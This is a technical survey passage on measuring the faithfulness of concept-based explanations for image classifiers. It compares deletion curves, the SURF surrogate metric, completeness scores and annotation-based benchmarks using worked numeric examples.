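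Zhou and Shah found that explanations optimised for a metric can also do well on some tests with a known answer, though not on all of them. They searched for the ranking of words with the best combined removal and insertion score, and reached 0.720 against LIME's 0.649. They then gave reviews random labels and planted text that revealed the label, so that a newly trained classifier had to rely on the planted text. When they added whole sentences to the reviews of one class only, 92% of the top-ranked words in the explanations found by search belonged to the planted text, compared with 84% for LIME, the next best. When they swapped common words such as "a" and "the" according to the label, the explanations found by search did slightly worse than SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

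The two readings of the tie are compatible. The four methods correctly measure how far the logit falls when a coefficient is set to zero, but the theorems give no reason to prefer that quantity to the one Gradient measures. At the last layer, multiplying each coefficient by its weight is enough to compute this drop. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers with more computation.

The tie is also useful for checking code. If Gradient-Input gets a C-μFidelity of 0.97 at the last layer, either the implementation has a bug or the test differs from the one in the theorem, perhaps because it records probabilities instead of logits.

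## Does a good score show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier?

An explanation can rank its concepts in the best possible order for removal and still describe the classifier badly, because a removal curve measures only how the classifier behaves once concepts are missing. Kumar and Ahuja argue that removal tests don't measure faithfulness at all. They would instead use the explanation to predict the classifier's outputs for ordinary photographs and measure the error.

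### The case against removing concepts

It is unclear how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero should remove the whole concept and leave every other concept unchanged, but Kumar and Ahuja point to heatmap research in which common replacement values guarantee neither. A check by Canizales and colleagues suggests that concepts have the same problem, since most of "wheels" remained in the classifier's own activations after they erased it. In a related preprint, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) found that concept-deletion scores depend on the deletion method.

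Deletion can also produce activations that no real photograph would. Training never constrained the network's behaviour on such activations, so the class score may have no sensible relation to the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack on heatmap-style explanations that exploits this. Researchers modified a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature. The model still used that feature on natural inputs, but a test that relied on unnatural ones could have missed it.

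The literature also lacks an agreed measure. Kumar and Ahuja list eight measures from seven concept methods, including ACE, CRAFT and MCD. No two of the methods' papers used the same measure, and none compared its measure with the others.

### Predicting the logits from the explanation

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to the network's final linear step. For a class c, let uₖ be the amount of concept k that the explanation method finds in the image, and let αₖ be the concept's importance score for that class. The surrogate predicts the logit as

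ŷ_c = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_K u_K

The surrogate has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate represents the mental calculation a reader must do to get from the listed concepts to the prediction, so a complicated one would leave much of the explaining to the reader.

SURF reports two errors, one for the logits y and one for the probabilities p:

MAE = average over images and classes of |y_c − ŷ_c|

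EMD = average over images of ½ · Σ |p_c − p̂_c|, summed over the classes

MAE is mean absolute error, and EMD is earth mover's distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The two errors compensate for each other's weaknesses. Logits have no common scale across networks, and averaging over 100 classes gives the predicted class very little weight. Probabilities have a fixed scale but depend mostly on the top class.

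### A check with random concepts

Nobody has a ground truth for faithfulness, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order from most to least faithful they knew in advance. The explanations were for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs. The first is perfectly faithful because it takes its concepts and importance scores directly from the weights of the final layer. The second keeps those concepts but has random importance scores, and the third has random concepts and random scores.

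They compared SURF with two older surrogates. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network on them. The surrogate from ConceptSHAP, another concept method, does the same but has to learn to rebuild the activations. The table gives the EMD and, in brackets, how often the surrogate and the network predict the same class.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
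|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0.865 (9.0%) |
| Random importance | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0 (100%) | 0.865 (9.0%) |
| Random concepts and importance | 0.883 (1.3%) | 0.882 (3.3%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

Random importance scores get a perfect result with ICE's surrogate because the surrogate never uses them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate ignores them too, and random concepts score far higher with it (97.6%) than perfect ones (9.0%). Random directions can retain enough information for a trained function to recover the class, which would explain the 97.6%. The 9.0% is harder to explain, because the perfect concepts determine the logits and so a good mapping ought to exist. The problem is probably in the training.

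SURF is the only one of the three that gets the order right, partly because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it explains, so the layer's own weights must give zero error. Its EMD scores also barely separate the two flawed explanations (0.862 and 0.883), although the first still predicts the right class 97.5% of the time.

This check did not include deletion curves. The perfect explanation for this network has only one concept per class, the class's own weight vector, so there would have been nothing to rank. A fair comparison would need a classifier with several known concepts per class.

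### Seven methods, three of them close to random

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. "Rank correlation" compares the surrogate's ranking of all the classes with the network's.

| Method | EMD | MAE | Rank correlation | Same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
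| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On this network, the random explanation from the earlier check had an MAE of 3.17 and an EMD of 0.883. By both measures, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO do about as badly or worse.

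The ranking of the methods changes with the task. When a MobileNetV2 network predicted attributes of celebrity portraits, MCD had the lowest MAE (2.83, against 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder) and reproduced 96.6% of the attributes. For a network that estimates people's ages from their faces, only two methods could be used. The sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6.

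The errors are large partly because most of these methods build each class's dictionary from images of that class alone. SURF then uses the police-van dictionary, for example, to predict the "police van" logit for photographs of dogs. Adding concepts often didn't help, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as their lists grew. HU-MCD did better with few concepts and MCD with many, which qualifies the claim, based on removal tests, that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD.

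### What a defender of deletion curves can answer

SURF can replace deletion curves only at the last layer, where the objection that deletion produces unnatural activations is weakest. Deleting a concept there subtracts its term from a sum, and the remaining terms keep their usual meaning even if the combination is strange. Kumar and colleagues concede that the problem is "muted" at this layer. The problem is serious in the middle of a network, but SURF doesn't apply there because the concepts no longer have a linear relation to the output. Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work.

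SURF also penalises importance scores that are not in the same units as logits. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance between 0 and 1 and are not designed to add up to a logit. CRAFT predicts the right class for 90.6% of the images, yet its EMD is almost the same as that of random concepts. This would happen if its predicted logits were all small, since the probabilities would then be nearly equal. With about 100 classes, equal probabilities give an EMD of about 0.88 if the network's average confidence in its top class is 0.89.

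The earlier van with four concepts shows how far the two tests can differ. Its true logit is 5, and the scores go into the surrogate unchanged:

| Importance scores | C-Deletion (lower is better) | Logit predicted by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.125 | 5 |
| Gradient-Input | 0.875 | 8 |
| Sobol indices | 0.875 or 1.375, depending on a tie | 1.6 |

Gradient is perfect by SURF's standard but not by C-Deletion's, and the reverse is true of Gradient-Input. SURF's surrogate treats a score as a weight per unit of the concept and multiplies it by the amount present. Gradient-Input scores already include that multiplication, so the surrogate counts the two units of tyre twice. Fitting a single scaling factor for each method before measuring the error would help Sobol indices, but it would add one learned parameter and wouldn't fix the double counting.

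A more basic reply is that accurate prediction doesn't show what the network depends on. Suppose a logo and lettering always appear together on vans, and that the logo adds 2 to the logit and the lettering adds 3. An explanation that credits the logo with 5 and the lettering with nothing predicts every logit exactly, so SURF finds no error. Deleting the logo alone exposes the mistake, because the logit falls by 2 instead of 5. Deletion can therefore separate concepts that always occur together, which SURF can't do because it checks the explanation only on combinations of concepts that occur in the test photographs.

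### Completeness and the learned mapping

The idea of judging concepts by what they predict is older than SURF. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ConceptSHAP and a completeness score, which measures how well someone could recover the right class from the concepts alone. Let s(x) be the concept scores of image x, let q be any mapping from those scores back to activations, and let g be the rest of the network. Completeness is

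η = (A − r) / (A₀ − r)

where A = max over q of P(g(q(s(x))) gives the correct class)

Here A₀ is the network's own accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. In one of the paper's experiments, an Inception-V3 with 90% accuracy sorts animals into 50 classes. If the concepts allowed 70% accuracy, and guessing gave 2%, completeness would be 0.68 / 0.88 = 0.77.

The completeness score describes a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, each with a probability of one half. The full set of concepts determines the output, so its completeness is 1. If even one concept is left out, the output can't be predicted better than chance, and completeness drops to 0. TCAV could miss these concepts altogether, because the sign of each one's effect depends on which others are present.

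Searching for complete concepts worked well in a test with a known answer. Yeh and colleagues generated pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes from ConceptSHAP's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal components, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. Only eight people tested each method, but the differences are large.

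The weak point is the search for the best q. Yeh and colleagues train a two-layer network with 500 hidden units as q, and a mapping this flexible can decode information that a reader of the explanation would never find. The 97.6% agreement from random concepts is an extreme case of this. Even when the concepts are the right ones, q can compute steps that the explanation leaves out. In the odd-number example, a list of concepts gets a completeness of 1, although it doesn't show that the model checks whether their number is odd.

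Completeness can also be high for a concept that the network ignores. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) reduces its main term to a simple formula for a single yes-or-no concept c and a prediction f that is either +1 or −1:

S = ½ + ½ · Σ |E[f | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ), for ℓ = ±1

In the St Bernard example, suppose that half of all images show grass, and that the network predicts "St Bernard" for 90% of the images with grass and 20% of those without. Then f averages 0.8 on images with grass and −0.6 on the rest, so S = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. Grass alone predicts the network's answer 85% of the time, even if that answer depends only on the dog.

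### What the dictionary leaves out

A deletion curve can look excellent although the concepts cover only part of the evidence. An image's activations consist of the dictionary's reconstruction and a remainder e:

a = uVᵀ + e

Suppose an image's logit for "police van" is 8, of which the concepts supply 5 and the remainder, e, supplies 3. The usual test discards e first, so removing the concepts lowers the logit from 5 to 0. If the strongest rival class has a fixed logit of 2.5, the network appears to need the concepts to predict "police van". But if e is kept, the logit falls from 8 to 3, and the network still predicts "police van" after every concept in the dictionary is removed.

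Running the network on uVᵀ + e instead of uVᵀ makes the curve start at the photograph's real score, and this can be done at any layer. At the last layer, it raises the whole logit curve by a constant, so it doesn't change which ranking scores best. The curve's final height then shows how much of the class score the concepts don't explain.

ICE's evaluation measures this gap as the difference between the original and reconstructed logits, divided by the size of the original. In the example, that is 3/8, or 0.375. This measure complements a deletion curve because it tests the dictionary and ignores the ranking. Kumar and Ahuja object that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full logit only by including a remainder that no one can show to a reader. Bhusal and colleagues' test of how CRAFT reconstructs trains shows that the gap can be large even for a well-known method.

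### Three kinds of sea

A removal test can give quite different results depending on whether ACE's wavy, calm and shiny sea count as three concepts or one, which Ghorbani and colleagues left open.

Suppose a network recognises ships and adds 4 to the ship logit if it detects any sea and 3 if it detects a hull. A photograph shows a hull and all three kinds of sea, so its ship logit is 7. The strongest rival class has a fixed logit of 2.5. Removing one kind of sea leaves the ship logit at 7, because the other two remain.

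| Dictionary | Drop when removed alone | Logits during removal, largest drop first | Removals needed to destroy the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of sea | hull 3, each sea 0 | 7, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 |
| One merged sea | sea 4, hull 3 | 7, 3, 0 | 2 |

The explanation gives all the credit to the hull when there are three sea concepts but ranks the sea first when there is only one, even though the network, photograph and fill are the same. Shapley values don't fully solve this problem. They divide the sea's 4 points equally among the three concepts, so each gets 1.33 and still ranks below the hull.

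Removing the sea concepts in pairs would also miss the redundancy, because the remaining one can replace the other two. The test has to remove all three together and compare the drop with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Here the joint drop is 4 and the sum is 0, so the concepts can replace one another.

Before scoring their animal concepts, Yeh and colleagues removed duplicates by dropping one of any two concept vectors with a dot product above 0.95, which reduced 70 concepts to 53. This removes vectors that point in nearly the same direction, but not concepts with different vectors that provide interchangeable evidence, as the logo and the lettering on a van might. Nearly parallel vectors also make the importance scores ambiguous. Two units of one vector give almost the same activations as one unit of each, so the factorisation algorithm may return either combination,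 and the scores depend on which one it returns.

### Evidence for the other classes

A curve for the predicted class doesn't show how the same concepts affect the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.50 for "police van", 0.45 for "ambulance" and 0.05 for "minibus", while an explanation leads to probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Both rank "police van" first, but the explanation doesn't show that the network gave "ambulance" almost the same probability. The EMD between the two sets of probabilities is ½ × (0.40 + 0.40 + 0) = 0.40.

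This happens in practice with ICE. In the benchmark, its surrogate output agreed with the network's top class 98.9% of the time, but its EMD was 0.628 and its rank correlation only 0.093. However, readers don't always need a metric that weights every class equally. MAE gives an error in the logit for "lobster" the same weight as one for "ambulance". Someone who asks why the network chose "police van" over "ambulance" would learn more from a removal curve of the difference between those two logits, and plotting that curve needs no new method.

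### Birds with labelled parts

Another approach compares explanations with human annotations instead of the network's outputs. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) used a dataset of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators had marked 112 attributes, such as a white throat, as present or absent, and recorded the central pixel of each of 12 body parts.

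They tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Such a model takes a trained network, finds a vector for each attribute much as TCAV does, and measures how far an image's activations extend along each vector. A new final layer then classifies the bird from these concept values alone. Aysel and colleagues propose three metrics:

- The concept global importance metric compares the model with the annotators' table of which species have which attributes. One version uses the cosine similarity between an attribute's weights for the 200 species and its row in that table. It ranges from −1 to 1.
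- The concept existence metric is the share of the most important concepts for a photograph that the annotators marked as present.
- The concept location metric is the share of those concepts whose heatmap, cut down to its most active region, contains the centre of the right body part.

The results were poor. Global similarity was often low or negative, and was −0.63 for black eyes. The most important concept was present in 49.3% of the photographs, and in 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. The most active twelfth of the heatmap contained the right body part 13.3% of the time, and the most active half contained it 59.0% of the time. A region placed at random would average about 8% and 50%, so the heatmaps located the part only slightly better than chance.

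However, a faithful explanation can still score low. A classifier might recognise a gull by the water behind it, and a faithful explanation would name the water, which isn't a bird part. Attributes can also matter by being absent. The existence metric ranks concepts by weight times concept value, and two negative numbers give a positive product. If a white throat counts against "American redstart" and the bird doesn't have one, "white throat" can rank first because it is absent. The metric would count that as an error, although a list that doesn't mark the concept as absent would still mislead its reader.

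Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks on whether the model identifies the concepts correctly, and acknowledge that the metrics don't directly measure how useful the concepts are as an explanation. The benchmark also reveals a problem that neither SURF nor a deletion curve would detect. In a bottleneck model, the class score is the weighted sum of the concept values, so the importance scores can be exactly right even when the concept names are wrong. When the researchers ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of the photographs, so the vectors carry some of their intended meaning. But the concepts that contribute most to the decision are often ones the bird doesn't have.

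### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a reason why so many tests of faithfulness conflict. Everyone agrees that an explanation should represent the model's behaviour accurately, but checking its accuracy requires a definite claim. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the list doesn't specify which.

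They break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published tests in this form and find three groups. The first group tests whether importance scores predict changes in the output, the second whether removing the chosen features lowers the score, and the third whether keeping those features preserves it. Their work covers heatmaps and selected features, but the concept metrics C-μFidelity, C-Deletion and C-Insertion fit the three groups in that order.

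Shanklin and colleagues call two tests non-equivalent if one prefers explanation A to B and the other prefers B to A for the same prediction. This can happen with the earlier classifier, which needs either the logo and lettering or the wheel, window and roof light. Keeping only {logo, lettering} preserves the prediction, but so does removing that set. Keeping only {logo, wheel} changes the prediction, and so does removing that set. Both measurements are correct, because the first test checks whether a set is sufficient for the prediction and the second checks whether the prediction depends on it.

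On this view, the test should depend on how the explanation will be used. The researchers' example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, and the notice is also meant to help applicants see where they fell short. For image classifiers, an engineer who wants to know whether covering a watermark will change the predictions needs a removal test, while a surrogate is better for someone who has to predict the network's outputs on new photographs.

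The argument doesn't justify every disagreement. Two fills meant to simulate a van without tyres may differ because one does it badly, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can introduce measurement error. The dispute between SURF and deletion curves also seems to involve more than the choice of comparison. Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness as reproducing the model's outputs, so for them the drop after a deletion is at best indirect evidence. Shanklin and colleagues' framework can describe such a conflict over what counts as evidence, but it is less helpful for settling it.

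### Concepts that people can use

Deletion curves and surrogate errors don't depend on what a reader takes a concept to be. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Those readers would draw different conclusions from the same importance score. In Grobrugge's study, participants called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, against 50% for MCD and 46% for ACE. But people matched MCD's concepts to new images less accurately than ACE's, because MCD's concepts within a class looked too much alike. When the count included only concepts that a participant had described differently from the others, the recognisable share fell to 38% for MCD and 61% for HU-MCD. The study excluded anyone who scored below the 20% expected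 from guessing, so the matching accuracies are probably a little too high.

The number of concepts matters as well. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports human studies that put the useful limit at 32 concepts or fewer. Some explanations can't become reasonably complete within that limit. In Vielhaben and colleagues' comparison, principal components needed far more concepts than that, while MCD needed only a few, each with many dimensions. Such concepts shorten the list but may be harder to put into words. ACE and CRAFT start with 25 concepts per class, which is within the limit for one class but not for two. Someone who wants to know why a network confuses police vans with ambulances would have to read both lists.
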